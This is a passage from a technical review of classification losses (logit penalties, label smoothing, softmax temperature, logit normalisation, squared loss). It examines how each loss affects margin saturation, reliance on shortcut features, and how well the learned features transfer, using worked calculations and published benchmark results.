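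Some of the improvement may also come from a shifted decision threshold, since all the margin-control losses used class-specific settings. Choosing models by accuracy averaged over the classes favours a network that predicts the smaller class more often than one trained with plain cross-entropy would. A baseline with a tuned threshold would show how much of the improvement comes from this shift.

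CelebA's labels limit what any method can achieve. Puli and colleagues trained a network with the damped loss on a subset with equal group sizes, which removes the shortcut, and it reached 89% on the worst group. In many of the pictures it got wrong, the person's hair colour did not match the label. The best margin-control result, 82.8%, is only about six points below that 89%.

An epoch on CelebA took about 20 minutes with either the margin-control losses or cross-entropy, compared with 80 for Just Train Twice and 180 for Correct-n-Contrast. But if group labels are available, retraining the last layer is also an option, and it gave Kirichenko and colleagues higher worst-group accuracy on CelebA and Waterbirds than any entry in the table.

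### Why learning rate and weight decay move the baseline

Puli and colleagues argue that the CelebA baseline is strong because a large learning rate and strong weight decay also keep margins small. The loss curves described earlier are consistent with this explanation.

A worked example shows how weight decay does this. Suppose every example has one feature with a signed value of s, and training adds (μ/2)w² to the average cross-entropy. The margin is sw, and it settles where

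1/(1 + exp(m)) = (μ/s²)·m

This is the equation for a logit penalty with λ = μ/s². Weight decay therefore caps the margin too, but the cap is higher for a stronger feature. With μ = 0.01, the margin settles at 3.4 for a feature of size 1 and at 7.2 for a feature of size 10. A logit penalty of 0.01 gives 3.4 in both cases. This may be why weight decay is an unreliable remedy. It limits saturation, but it also penalises a strong feature less than a weak one for the same margin.

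The effect of the learning rate is less clear. Puli and colleagues suggest that large steps make training unstable and so prevent the margins from growing. But in linear logistic regression, the coefficients keep growing even with very large constant steps, so instability alone doesn't cap the margins there, though deep networks may behave differently. Stopping early also keeps margins small, and the best CelebA network came from epoch 13 of 20.

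Adding a logit penalty to a network that already has small margins should bring little improvement. Puli and colleagues report that the margin-control losses did well with every learning rate and weight decay they tried, whereas cross-entropy needed tuning. Some of the penalty's value may therefore be that it makes results depend less on the choice of these settings.

### Medical images

Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues tested the penalty on images of prostate tissue in *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021). They first created a shortcut by cutting 16 small squares out of 25% of the benign training images and 2.5% of the cancerous ones. In the test set, every cancerous image had the squares and no benign image did.

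| Training | Accuracy | Cancerous images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 75.2% | 52.3% |
| Logit penalty with class-specific targets | 83.7% | 71.5% |
| Weight decay, squares in every training image | 87.5% | 83.2% |

The plain penalty did not help. Only the version with four settings did, after extensive tuning on the test set, and small changes to the settings lost much of the gain. The tuned targets were again lopsided. A single logit would settle at about −1.0 for benign images and +6.0 for cancerous ones. Accuracy on benign images fell from 98.1% to 95.9%, as one would expect if the network had become more likely to predict cancer.

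The plain penalty did better when the hospital or scanner changed. Pohjonen and colleagues trained some networks on slides from Helsinki with the penalty at λ = 0.01, and others with weight decay instead. The penalised networks were 0.35 points more accurate on the test set most similar to the training slides, and 9.5 points more accurate on slides from a Dutch hospital. On artificially blurred images, the gain reached 12.4 points.

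Differences in staining probably account for much of the Dutch result. Adjusting the colours to match the Helsinki slides raised the accuracy of the networks trained with weight decay by 7.5 points, but they were still less accurate than the penalised networks. The researchers turned weight decay off whenever they used the penalty, so the experiment doesn't show what the penalty adds to weight decay.

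The chest X-ray results are harder to use because the paper claims that the penalised networks detected COVID-19 significantly better, but the figures in its text show the opposite. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, was 0.778 with the penalty and 0.812 with weight decay. Adding a large set of negative images from a single hospital, which made the hospital a shortcut, lowered the score by 0.067 with the penalty and 0.065 with weight decay. These drops are nearly equal, so the penalty gave no extra protection against that shortcut even if the text has the two labels swapped.

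Lim and colleagues (2026) also found almost no difference between plain cross-entropy and the logit penalty on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the penalty they define has no class-specific targets. Across these studies, every clear gain against a strong shortcut in photographs or tissue images came from losses with separate settings for the two classes. Part of the benefit may therefore come from moving the decision boundary.

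### Choosing the penalty

It is easier to choose a target margin first and calculate λ from it:

λ = 1/(m*·(1 + exp(m*)))

| Target margin | Confidence | λ, for a penalty of (λ/2)·f² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.060 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.016 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.0045 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0013 |

The margins of an ordinary cross-entropy run show which targets are worth trying. If examples with the strong feature reach a margin of 8 while a probe for the secondary feature is still improving, targets of 2, 3 and 4 would all affect training. If the margins never pass 3, a target of 4 would have almost no effect.

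The table assumes a single logit. Many two-class networks have two, and if these are equal and opposite, the margin is twice the size of each. With λ = 0.1, the target margin is 2.13 if the code sums the two squared logits and 2.65 if it averages them, as Pohjonen and colleagues' sample code does. Printing the training margins after a short run is the safest way to check that the penalty has the intended strength.

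The next check is whether margins become equal across groups. With group labels, one can compare the mean margin on examples where the features agree with the mean margin on examples where they conflict, separately for training and validation data. Without them, the spread of validation margins within each class is a rougher guide.

Settings should be chosen on validation data, not the test set. With group labels, worst-group accuracy is a sensible criterion. Without them, Puli and colleagues recommend accuracy averaged over the classes, because when the core feature predicts the label perfectly, only a network that relies mainly on it can get the highest score. This reasoning fails if the core feature is noisy, because a classifier that relies on the shortcut can then score higher, as in the earlier noisy-core example.

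The baseline needs equal tuning and a tuned decision threshold. It is best to start with one λ for both classes. If only class-specific values of λ help, comparison with the threshold-tuned baseline becomes essential.

### When equal margins mislead

A network with enough parameters can give every training example the same margin by memorising the examples that conflict with the shortcut. The training margins then look ideal, but the validation margins of conflicting examples stay low or negative. Changing λ won't fix this in the kernel regime, because every λ leads to the same predicted classes. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that uniform-margin solutions are not unique in overparameterised models. All their benchmark networks were overparameterised, so their theorem doesn't explain the gains in the table.

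If the core feature is noisy, however, and the model can't memorise the noise, the margins stay spread out. A stronger penalty then brings the classifier closer to the squared-loss solution, which relied more on the shortcut in the noisy-core example. When this happens, accuracy on conflicting validation examples falls as λ rises, even though average accuracy hardly changes, and a weaker penalty is better.

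A penalised loss, like any loss with a finite target, can erase a rare secondary feature that always accompanies a strong one. In the earlier example, the rare feature's coefficient shrinks by a factor of 2.7 about every 11 units of time under squared loss, every 47 with λ = 0.1 and every 264 with λ = 0.01. To detect this, one can record the logits of images that contain only the secondary feature at several checkpoints. If the logits rise and then fall back towards zero, training should stop near the peak or use a loss such as hinge, which never penalises a margin for being too large.

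## Label smoothing and temperature

Label smoothing and temperature can both delay saturation, but they affect secondary features differently because only smoothing gives the loss a minimum at a finite margin. It does this by moving the target. Temperature divides the logits by a constant, so the loss still keeps falling as the margin grows.

### Where the smoothed gradient vanishes

Label smoothing takes a fraction a of the target probability and spreads it evenly over all K classes. The correct class then has a target of 1 − a + a/K, and each wrong class has a target of a/K. Under softmax cross-entropy, the push on each logit is its target minus its predicted probability, so all the pushes vanish when the two are equal. The gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which gives

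gap = ln((1 − a + a/K) / (a/K)) = ln((K(1 − a) + a) / a)

The table uses this formula with a = 0.1. The last column gives the softmax margin defined earlier, which is the correct logit minus all the wrong logits combined.

| Classes | Target for the correct class | Target gap | Target margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.0% | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| 10 | 91.0% | 4.51 | 2.31 |
| 100 | 90.1% | 6.80 | 2.21 |
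| 1,000 | 90.0% | 9.11 | 2.20 |

The cap on the gap loosens as the number of classes grows. With 1,000 classes, a would have to be 0.98 to hold the gap to 3. But the correct logit needs a bigger lead when it has more competitors, and the target margin falls slightly. A gap of 5 therefore counts as overconfident in a two-class task but underconfident in a 1,000-class one, and the loose cap does not mean that smoothing is weak on ImageNet.

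With two classes, smoothing of 0.1 has the same target margin as a logit penalty of λ = 0.017. Past that target, the penalty pulls the margin back more strongly. At a margin of 10, it pulls with a weight of 0.17, while smoothing's pull never exceeds 0.05. If the model can give every training example the target margin, doing so minimizes both losses, and in the kernel regime, training from zero with either loss ends at the same uniform-margin solution as squared loss.

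Smoothing also sets the same target for every wrong class. The loss therefore penalizes a network for giving a cat picture a higher logit for "dog" than for "truck", even if the picture looks more like a dog than a truck.

### Why smoothing prefers a constant feature

A feature that contributes the same amount to every example's margin can bring all of them to the target at once. A feature that contributes 2 to some examples and 6 to others leaves some short of the target or pushes others past it. Near the target, the average smoothed loss with two classes exceeds its minimum by about

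½ · p(1 − p) · (variance of the margin)

where p is the target probability of the correct class and the average margin is on target. For a = 0.1, a standard deviation of 1 in the margins costs about 0.024.

Chidambaram and Ge (2024) prove this preference for linear binary classifiers in *For Better or For Worse?*. They divide the input's dimensions into a low-variance feature, such as a fixed background, and a high-variance feature, such as the object in the foreground. Their result for cross-entropy assumes that the high-variance feature separates the classes better, meaning that for every vector in the low-variance dimensions, some vector of the same length in the high-variance dimensions gives a larger margin on every example.

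Under this assumption, the minimiser of cross-entropy with weight decay and the max-margin solution both have at least half of their squared length in the high-variance dimensions. Their theorem for label smoothing drops the separation assumption and requires only that the low-variance feature be informative and that the signed high-variance feature vary. For any smoothing between 0 and 1, the coefficients on the high-variance feature shrink to zero as the variance of the signed low-variance feature shrinks to zero. They prove the same for Mixup, which trains on blends of two inputs and their labels.

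To see how large the difference can be, suppose the low-variance feature always has a signed value of 1, and the high-variance feature has a value of 2 in half the examples and 6 in the other half.

| | Low-variance coefficient | High-variance coefficient | Smallest margin if the low-variance feature flips | Smallest margin if the high-variance feature flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-margin solution | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −2.2 |
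| Label smoothing, 0.1 | 2.94 | 0 | −2.94 | 2.94 |

If the constant feature is the shortcut, the smoothed classifier gets every example wrong once the shortcut reverses, and the max-margin classifier gets them all right. If the varying feature is the shortcut, the results are the other way round.

The theorem describes the minimiser, which training takes a while to reach. When gradient descent takes small steps from zero, the high-variance feature's coefficient first grows about four times as fast as the constant feature's, because the high-variance feature has an average signed value of 4. Smoothing then slowly shifts the model's reliance to the constant feature. Until about 25 units of time, examples with a high-variance value of 2 would still be classified correctly if the constant feature were reversed, so a run stopped before then would show no harm from smoothing.

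### Whether the shortcut is the constant feature

Chidambaram and Ge present label smoothing's preference for constant features as a drawback because they have fixed backgrounds in mind. The preference would help in Puli and colleagues' linear task, where the core feature is constant and the shortcut varies.

For independent signed features, squared loss gives a rough guide to which one dominates. Each feature's average contribution to the logit is proportional to

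(mean of the signed feature)² / (its variance)

Suppose the shortcut is ±1 and agrees with a fraction of the labels, and the core feature is the label plus Gaussian noise. Strong label smoothing behaves nearly the same as a strong logit penalty, because both bring the target margin close to zero.

| Shortcut agrees with | Shortcut's mean²/variance | Accuracy the core feature needs, alone, to contribute as much |
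|---|---|---|
| 90% of labels | 1.8 | 91% |
| 95% of labels | 4.3 | 98% |
| 99% of labels | 24 | more than 99.99% |

A shortcut that agrees with 99% of labels would outweigh almost any core feature found in photographs. Anyone considering smoothing can estimate these quantities by multiplying each probe's score on the training set by the label, then comparing the spread within each class with the mean. The figures do not account for memorisation, which lets a large network reach the target on every example, whichever feature it uses.

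The extension to general models is less informative than the linear theorem. Chidambaram and Ge prove that the smoothed loss of any model exceeds its minimum by at least a constant times the variance of the predicted probabilities within each class, but plain cross-entropy satisfies the same kind of inequality, with a constant of ½. The two losses differ in how they affect the logits. Margins of 8 and 15 both give probabilities close to 1, so plain cross-entropy barely distinguishes them, whereas smoothing pulls both down to the target. Neither inequality determines which input features the network uses to make its outputs constant within each class.

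*Cross Entropy Versus Label Smoothing* (Guo et al., 2025) derives the exact minimisers of both losses in the unconstrained feature model, which treats each example's hidden features as free variables. It finds that smoothing gives a better-conditioned problem that should converge faster. The analysis has a similar limit, because the model has no inputs and so cannot represent a shortcut in them.

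### Two tests with planted shortcuts

Few studies seem to have tested label smoothing directly on shortcut data, and published results on standard benchmarks such as Waterbirds and CelebA are hard to find. Chidambaram and Ge ran two small experiments.

In the first experiment, they trained logistic regression to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, and apples from aquarium fish in CIFAR-100. They replaced the red value of each training picture's top-left pixel with +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, and left the test pictures unchanged. They tried 20 amounts of smoothing from 0 to 0.75 and 20 strengths of weight decay from 0 to 0.1, running each five times. Test error was high at every amount of smoothing and much lower at every positive strength of weight decay.

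The smoothing sweep includes zero, which is plain cross-entropy without weight decay, and that setting also failed. The experiment therefore shows that weight decay helped, but not that smoothing made anything worse.

The test error may also overstate how much the models relied on the pixel during training. Chidambaram and Ge trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures for 2,000 steps (100 passes in batches of 500), using Adam with a learning rate of 0.005. An Adam step seldom changes a coefficient by much more than the learning rate, so the pixel's coefficient could reach about 10. In training, a coefficient of that size is multiplied by 0.1 and adds only about 1 to a logit. In the unaltered test pictures, it multiplies an ordinary red value, which is about 1 in size after standardisation, so it moves the logit by about 10 for reasons that have little to do with the label.

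This would explain why Chidambaram and Ge got the same results even with a planted value of 0.00001, which could have added only about 0.0001 to a training logit. Adam rescales small gradients, so it would still have enlarged the planted value's coefficient, and weight decay would have shrunk the coefficient again. Repeating the experiment with the planted pixel's sign flipped at test time would measure reliance more directly.

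The second experiment is closer to that design. Chidambaram and Ge gave each digit class in MNIST a faint background colour and permuted the colours among the classes for testing, so the background pointed to a wrong digit. A network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units had high test error at every amount of smoothing, including zero, and lower error at every positive strength of weight decay. They kept the colours faint because weight decay would not have worked otherwise, as one would expect, since the network needs only small coefficients to use a bright background. The background in Waterbirds is not faint, so these results give little reason to expect weight decay to succeed there.

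A more informative experiment would test each amount of smoothing with the same set of weight decay strengths. It would also record accuracy on conflicting examples at several checkpoints, since the worked example suggests that harm from smoothing may appear late in training.

### Misclassified examples

Examples that conflict with a shortcut are often misclassified early in training, and they are the ones that push a network towards the core feature. *MaxSup* (2025) argues that smoothing handles such mistakes badly. Smoothed cross-entropy equals plain cross-entropy plus

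a·(z_y − z̄)

where z_y is the correct logit and z̄ is the average of all the logits. Writing the term as a sum over classes gives (a/K)·Σ(z_y − z_k). For each wrong class whose logit is below the correct one, this adds a cost for a large lead, which is the intended effect. If a wrong logit is above the correct one, its part of the sum is negative, and it becomes more negative as the wrong class's lead grows. The paper calls this second part error amplification.

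Its remedy replaces the correct logit with the largest one, so the extra term becomes a·(z_max − z̄). This changes the term only for misclassified examples, where it now pushes down the largest wrong logit.

In an ablation on ImageNet, the first part of the smoothing term accounted for the gain in accuracy, and the second part on its own gave lower accuracy than plain cross-entropy. *MaxSup* also found that smoothing packs each class's hidden features into tighter clusters and that the new term preserves more of the variation within a class. None of its experiments used a shortcut benchmark, and variation within a class can come from backgrounds just as well as from a neglected core feature.

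The term "error amplification" overstates the effect on the gradients, for example when a network trained on ten classes with label smoothing of 0.1 assigns 2% probability to the correct class and 90% to a wrong one.

| Loss | Push on the correct logit | Push on the leading wrong logit |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | +0.98 | −0.90 |
| Label smoothing | +0.89 | −0.89 |
| MaxSup | +0.99 | −0.99 |

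Smoothing reduces the push on the correct logit by a(1 − 1/K), or 0.09 here, but does not reverse the correction. Generalised cross-entropy, by contrast, gives confident mistakes almost no weight.

The noise-free version of the linear shortcut task suggests that this reduction matters less than the finite target. In that task, the calculated time at which the core feature begins to decide conflicting examples is 10.1 units under cross-entropy, about 8.7 with smoothing of 0.1, and about 7.7 with MaxSup. Smoothing slightly weakens the gradient from conflicting examples, but it weakens the gradient from the confident majority proportionally more, which shifts the balance towards the core feature.

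### Temperature in a linear model

For a linear model with two classes and coefficients w, training with a temperature T changes the loss to log(1 + exp(−m/T)). This is the ordinary logistic loss for a model with coefficients v = w/T. A gradient step of size η on w changes v exactly as a step of size η/T² would under the ordinary loss. Starting from zero, the model therefore follows the same path at any temperature, but T² times more slowly and with coefficients T times as large.

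At a higher temperature, the loss still has an exponential tail, so on separable data the coefficients still approach the max-margin direction. Saturation comes later, but by then the model has made the same trade-offs between features.

This can mislead anyone who changes only the temperature. In the earlier example, one picture in ten has a rare feature alongside the strong one. Under the exponential loss, the rare feature's coefficient was 8.4% of the strong feature's after 100 units of time. At a temperature of 4 and the same learning rate, it is 9.2%. The gain comes entirely from training less, since the model has reached the point that the ordinary run passed after 6.25 units. Multiplying the learning rate by 16 would remove the gain.

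*Temperature check* (Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues, 2020) derives the same rescaling for networks in the kernel regime. In its plots of training against the rescaled time, runs at different temperatures followed the same curve early on if they started from the same scaled logits.

Weight decay breaks this equivalence. Substituting v for w multiplies the penalty by T², so a linear model trained at a temperature of 4 behaves like one trained at a temperature of 1 with 16 times the weight decay. Agarwala and colleagues solve the extreme case, in which weight decay keeps all the scaled logits small. The final model is then proportional to the result of a single gradient step over the whole training set, taken when all the examples still have equal weight.

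In the first rare-feature example, combining high temperature with weight decay would leave the rare feature's coefficient at 10% of the strong feature's, whereas under cross-entropy without decay this ratio tends to zero. In the other example, where the rare feature replaces the strong one, the ratio would be 11%, whereas under cross-entropy without decay the two coefficients tend to become equal. The combination is therefore another way to keep the easy majority influential, with the same advantages and drawbacks as a heavy tail.

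After training, practitioners often divide a network's logits by a constant, called the temperature, so that its confidence matches its accuracy. This doesn't change the hidden features or the order of the logits, so the predicted classes and worst-group accuracy stay the same.

### Temperature in deep networks

In a deep network, the temperature also affects how much the features change. A network trained at a high temperature has to produce larger raw logits to reach the same confidence, so its parameters must move further from their starting values. Agarwala and colleagues show that such a network has learned less by the time it leaves the kernel regime.

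The table gives the secondary feature's share of the logit when the network reaches 95% confidence in the earlier two-layer example, which has a strong feature of 3 and a secondary feature of 1.

| Temperature | Raw margin at 95% confidence | Share in the two-layer model | Share in a linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.0% | 10% |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5% | 10% |
| 10 | 30 | 0.33% | 10% |
| 100 | 300 | 0.07% | 10% |

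In the two-layer model, a higher temperature delays saturation, which gives the strong feature more time to outgrow the weaker one and makes the neglect of the weaker feature worse. All the examples in this model are identical, so the calculation leaves out any benefit that delayed saturation might bring when examples differ.

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Softmax*, found a similar narrowing in real networks. They compared ordinary training with training at high temperature, and counted how many independent directions the logits occupied after training, which they call the solution's rank. They also trained linear probes on every layer to classify images from a different dataset. The last two columns show how much less accurate the final layer's probe was than the best layer's, as a proportion of the best layer's accuracy.

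| Network and training data | Rank, ordinary | Rank, high temperature | Probe loss, ordinary | Probe loss, high temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 99 | 59 | 19% | 50% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 99 | 72 | 16% | 51% |
| ResNet-50, 100 ImageNet classes | 99 | 27 | 5% | 50% |
| ResNet-50, full ImageNet | 947 | 128 | 5% | 22% |

Their explanation resembles the two-layer calculation. At a high temperature, the scaled logits start close to zero and every class gets nearly the same probability. To leave this state, the network has to enlarge its logits quickly, and the fastest way is to align the largest directions of each layer's weights with the largest directions of its incoming activations. These directions then grow multiplicatively through the layers and dominate the rest. A layer's weight gradient can't have a higher rank than its incoming activations, so this collapse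 onto a few directions also restricts what the network can learn next.

A feature that seems to be missing just before the logits may still be decodable from an earlier layer of the same network, where the probes are more accurate.

Three further results suggest that the initial size of the logits matters, regardless of what determines it. Smaller starting weights lowered the rank of a fully connected network, and adjusting the temperature to equalise the initial logits gave networks with different initialisations nearly the same rank. VGG-19, which starts with much smaller logits than a ResNet, collapsed even at a temperature of 1. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales the activations inside the network, prevented the collapse. The effect was much weaker with squared error applied to the softmax probabilities, where the rank fell only from 99 to 95 and the probe loss rose from 10% to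 20%.

Masarczyk and colleagues didn't test shortcuts, and a narrower representation could drop a shortcut as easily as a core feature. Outside ImageNet, they kept the learning rate fixed as they raised the temperature, so by the rescaling above, their high-temperature networks began with a far smaller effective learning rate. Agarwala and colleagues found that the best learning rate grows in proportion to the temperature. Tuning the learning rate at each temperature would show how much of the collapse remains.

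High temperature made a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 better at recognising that CIFAR-10 pictures came from another dataset. With a detector based on the geometry of the last hidden layer, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.64 to 0.77. Masarczyk and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since the features in the same networks' final layers were less transferable.

The temperature that gives the highest accuracy on ordinary test data varies widely between architectures. Agarwala and colleagues found that a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 did best near 0.1 with batch normalisation and near 100 without it. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet did best at about 3.3, with 77.4% accuracy against 76.5% for the baseline. Recurrent networks that classified film reviews had their best average accuracy near 1. Their best single runs used higher temperatures, but other runs at those temperatures failed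 to train. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, networks finished with scaled logits of similar size at every temperature, except for a poorly performing group with very large initial logits. The researchers conclude that the differences in accuracy came from how training proceeded and not from the networks' final confidence, which is evidence against explaining them by saturation.

*Analytical Softmax Temperature Setting from Feature Dimensions for Model- and Domain-Robust Classification* (2025) proposes inserting batch normalisation before the output layer, then calculating the training temperature from properties of the network and the task. The aim is again accuracy, so a temperature chosen this way may not also balance the features.

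### Normalised logits

Normalization can prevent a network from lowering its loss simply by scaling up its logits. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei et al., 2022) introduced LogitNorm, which divides each example's logit vector by its length and then by a temperature τ. Cosine softmax, common in face recognition, instead uses the cosine of the angle between the hidden features and each class's weight vector, also divided by τ. In both methods, doubling the network's raw output leaves the loss unchanged.

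Whether this prevents saturation depends on τ. For a logit vector of length 1, the correct logit's lead is largest when all the wrong logits are equal. The largest possible gap after dividing by τ is then

√(K/(K − 1)) / τ

The table gives the corresponding margins and the gradient weight on the correct scaled logit, before the normalisation step.

| Classes | Largest margin, τ = 1 | Weight there | Largest margin, τ = 0.05 | Weight there | Weight at half the largest gap, τ = 0.05 |
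|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.20 | 28.3 | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | −1.1 | 0.76 | 18.9 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0002 |
| 1,000 | −5.9 | 0.997 | 13.1 | 0.000002 | 0.04 |

At a temperature of 1, the softmax can't become confident, and with 1,000 classes it can't give the correct class a probability of even 1%. Practitioners therefore use small temperatures, and at 0.05 the examples saturate much as they do under ordinary cross-entropy. With two or ten classes, the largest margins at that temperature exceed the point at which standard 32-bit softmax code rounds the gradient to zero. Cosine softmax behaves similarly, with a largest margin of K/((K − 1)τ) for K classes and temperature τ, or about 22 for ten classes at τ = 0.05.

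Capping the margin of a LogitNorm network at 5 requires a τ of about 0.15 with ten classes and about 0.084 with 1,000 classes. One can therefore choose the cap deliberately, as with the target margin of a logit penalty.

LogitNorm gives the loss a finite minimum, which every example reaches at the same pattern of logits, so like other finite-target losses, it should favour features that give constant outputs. It also removes the part of each example's gradient that would only lengthen its logit vector. But the strong feature alone may be enough to turn the vector in the right direction, and the secondary feature then receives as little gradient as it would without normalisation.

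Logit normalisation can fail with two classes. If a network's two logits are equal and opposite, normalisation leaves only their signs, so the gradient is zero even for a misclassified example. A network with a single logit has the same problem.

### Temperature in contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a network without labels, usually to match two altered copies of the same picture among many others. The loss uses a softmax over cosine similarities divided by a temperature, so the calculations above also apply here, with the other pictures (called negatives) in place of the wrong classes.

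Suppose the two copies have a similarity of 0.9, and each of 255 negatives has a similarity of 0.3. At a temperature of 0.5, the margin is −4.3 and the gradient weight is 0.99. Lowering the temperature to 0.05 raises the margin to 6.5 and reduces the weight to 0.0016, so easy matches can saturate at low temperatures.

A lower temperature also concentrates the gradient on the most similar negatives. A negative with a similarity of 0.5 gets 1.5 times the gradient of one with 0.3 at a temperature of 0.5, and 55 times at 0.05. If the network has already learned colour, the most similar negatives will tend to be pictures of the same colour, which the network can't use colour to tell apart. Here faster saturation on easy comparisons can direct training towards a secondary feature, because every match also involves hard comparisons.

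Robinson and colleagues (2021) found in *Can Contrastive Learning Avoid Shortcut Solutions?* that making the comparisons harder improved the representation of some features but suppressed others that the network had previously represented well. Their alternative, implicit feature modification, perturbs the hidden representations during training to remove the features the network currently uses to tell pictures apart. This method reduced the suppression.

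Later work attributes more of this suppression to gradient descent. In *Which Features Are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue and colleagues (2023) argue from a theoretical analysis that gradient descent's bias towards simple solutions is a key reason why easy features irrelevant to the class can suppress harder relevant ones. They recommend larger embeddings and better data augmentation, neither of which changes the loss tail. For example, randomly altering the colours of two copies of an image makes colour useless for matching them, so the network has to use other features at any temperature.

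## What changing the loss costs in accuracy and transfer

On standard benchmarks, replacing cross-entropy usually changes average accuracy by a point or two at most, but it can make the hidden features much less useful for other tasks. Squared loss, the clearest example, roughly matches cross-entropy on accuracy but does far worse on transfer.

### Squared loss on ordinary tasks

Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, compared the two losses on language, speech and vision tasks. They took architectures and settings that other researchers had chosen for cross-entropy, and changed only the learning rate and, for most tasks with many classes, the scale of the loss. By their count, squared loss did at least as well as cross-entropy on 22 of 28 tasks, averaged over five runs each. Some of the larger and smaller differences were:

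| Task and network | Measure | Squared loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching sentences (MRPC), BERT | Accuracy | 83.8% | 82.1% |
| Matching sentences (MRPC), LSTM with CNN | Accuracy | 73.2% | 69.4% |
| Speech (Librispeech), VGG with BLSTM | Character error rate | 9.7% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | Accuracy | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Accuracy | 76.2% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | Accuracy | 74.6% | 77.0% |

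Squared loss matched or beat cross-entropy in 12 of 14 language comparisons and 7 of 8 speech comparisons. Some of these leads are smaller than the variation between runs. On film reviews, for example, BERT scored 0.1 points higher with squared loss, but runs with the same loss had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 points. In vision, most of squared loss's deficit comes from EfficientNet, so Hui and Belkin warn against concluding that cross-entropy suits images and squared loss suits text.

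Squared loss sometimes needed longer training. The ResNet-50 reached 76.0% accuracy with the same number of steps as cross-entropy, and 76.2% with 50% more.

### Rescaling for many classes

For squared loss, Hui and Belkin remove the softmax and train the network's raw outputs towards a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. With C classes and correct class c, their rescaled version is

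loss = (1/C)·[k·(f_c − M)² + Σ f_i²], with the sum over the wrong classes i

The factor k gives the correct class more weight, and M replaces 1 as the target for that class's output. With 1,000 classes and all outputs at zero, the unscaled loss pushes the correct output up with a gradient of only 0.002. Hui and Belkin used k = 15 and M = 30 for ImageNet, which raises the gradient to 0.9.

A larger learning rate would also enlarge the gradient, but unlike k, it would not change the balance between the correct output and the 999 wrong ones. In a linear model trained from zero, changing M scales every output by the same factor and leaves the predictions unchanged, but in a deep network, a larger M requires larger changes to the parameters, much as a high training temperature does.

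Hui and Belkin say they rescale the loss for tasks with 42 or more classes, but they list no rescaling for enwik8, a text-prediction task with 204 classes. Squared loss scored 76.7% on enwik8 and cross-entropy scored 77.5%, making it one of the two language comparisons where squared loss did worse. Rescaling might have closed that gap.

### Better accuracy with less transferable features

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine objectives. They then froze the networks and trained linear probes on the last hidden layer to classify images from eight other datasets, including foods, bird species, car models and flowers. Separately, they fine-tuned the whole network on each dataset.

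They also measured class separation, defined as

R² = 1 − (average distance within a class) / (average distance overall)

where the distance between two pictures is one minus the cosine of the angle between their hidden activations. A value of 1 means that all the pictures in a class point in exactly the same direction. In the table, the probe averages are calculated from the eight results that Kornblith and colleagues report for each loss.

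| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Probe average | Probe, car models | Fine-tuned average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 76.0% | 60.3% | 86.2% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 74.3% | 54.8% | 86.3% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9% | 0.427 | 74.6% | 56.1% | 86.3% |
| Logit normalisation | 77.8% | 0.517 | 69.9% | 45.4% | 85.2% |
| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 0.601 | 70.6% | 48.3% | 86.2% |
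| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 65.8% | 36.7% | 85.1% |
| Squared loss | 77.2% | 0.845 | 48.3% | 15.3% | 85.6% |

(Sigmoid cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The other two objectives, dropout and stronger weight decay on the last layer, follow the same pattern.)

Every alternative had higher ImageNet accuracy than softmax cross-entropy but lower average accuracy on the probes. The logit penalty gained 0.7 points on ImageNet and lost about 5 on the probes. Squared loss gained a statistically insignificant 0.2 points on ImageNet and lost almost 28 on the probes. The pattern was similar with Inception v3, a network without residual connections. Even on chest X-rays, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs, probes generally did best on features from softmax cross-entropy and worst on those from squared loss.

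Fine-tuning removed most of these differences. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained with different losses had similar activations until about the thirteenth of the ResNet's 16 blocks. Fine-tuning changes the late layers most, so it can undo much of the loss's effect on them.

### Why tighter classes can lose information

ImageNet has no classes for particular car models. A network can therefore lower its training loss by giving different models of sports car the same activations in its last hidden layer. If those activations were exactly the same, no probe on that layer could tell the car models apart.

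This loss occurs only when the differences within a class shrink relative to other variation that a linear probe can't remove. If both shrink together, the probe can compensate with a larger coefficient. Suppose two car models are centered at +0.3 and −0.3 along some direction, and unrelated variation along it has a standard deviation of 0.1. A probe using that direction is right 99.9% of the time. If the centers move to ±0.1 and the unrelated variation stays the same, accuracy falls to 84%, and at ±0.02 it falls to 58%.

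Tighter classes help when the new task has the same classes. Kornblith and colleagues discarded the last layer and trained a new one to recognise the original ImageNet classes from 40,000 pictures. Features from softmax cross-entropy now did worst, and features with more class separation did much better. This may also explain why label smoothing beat softmax cross-entropy, by 92.9% to 92.0%, on a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 of which are ImageNet classes.

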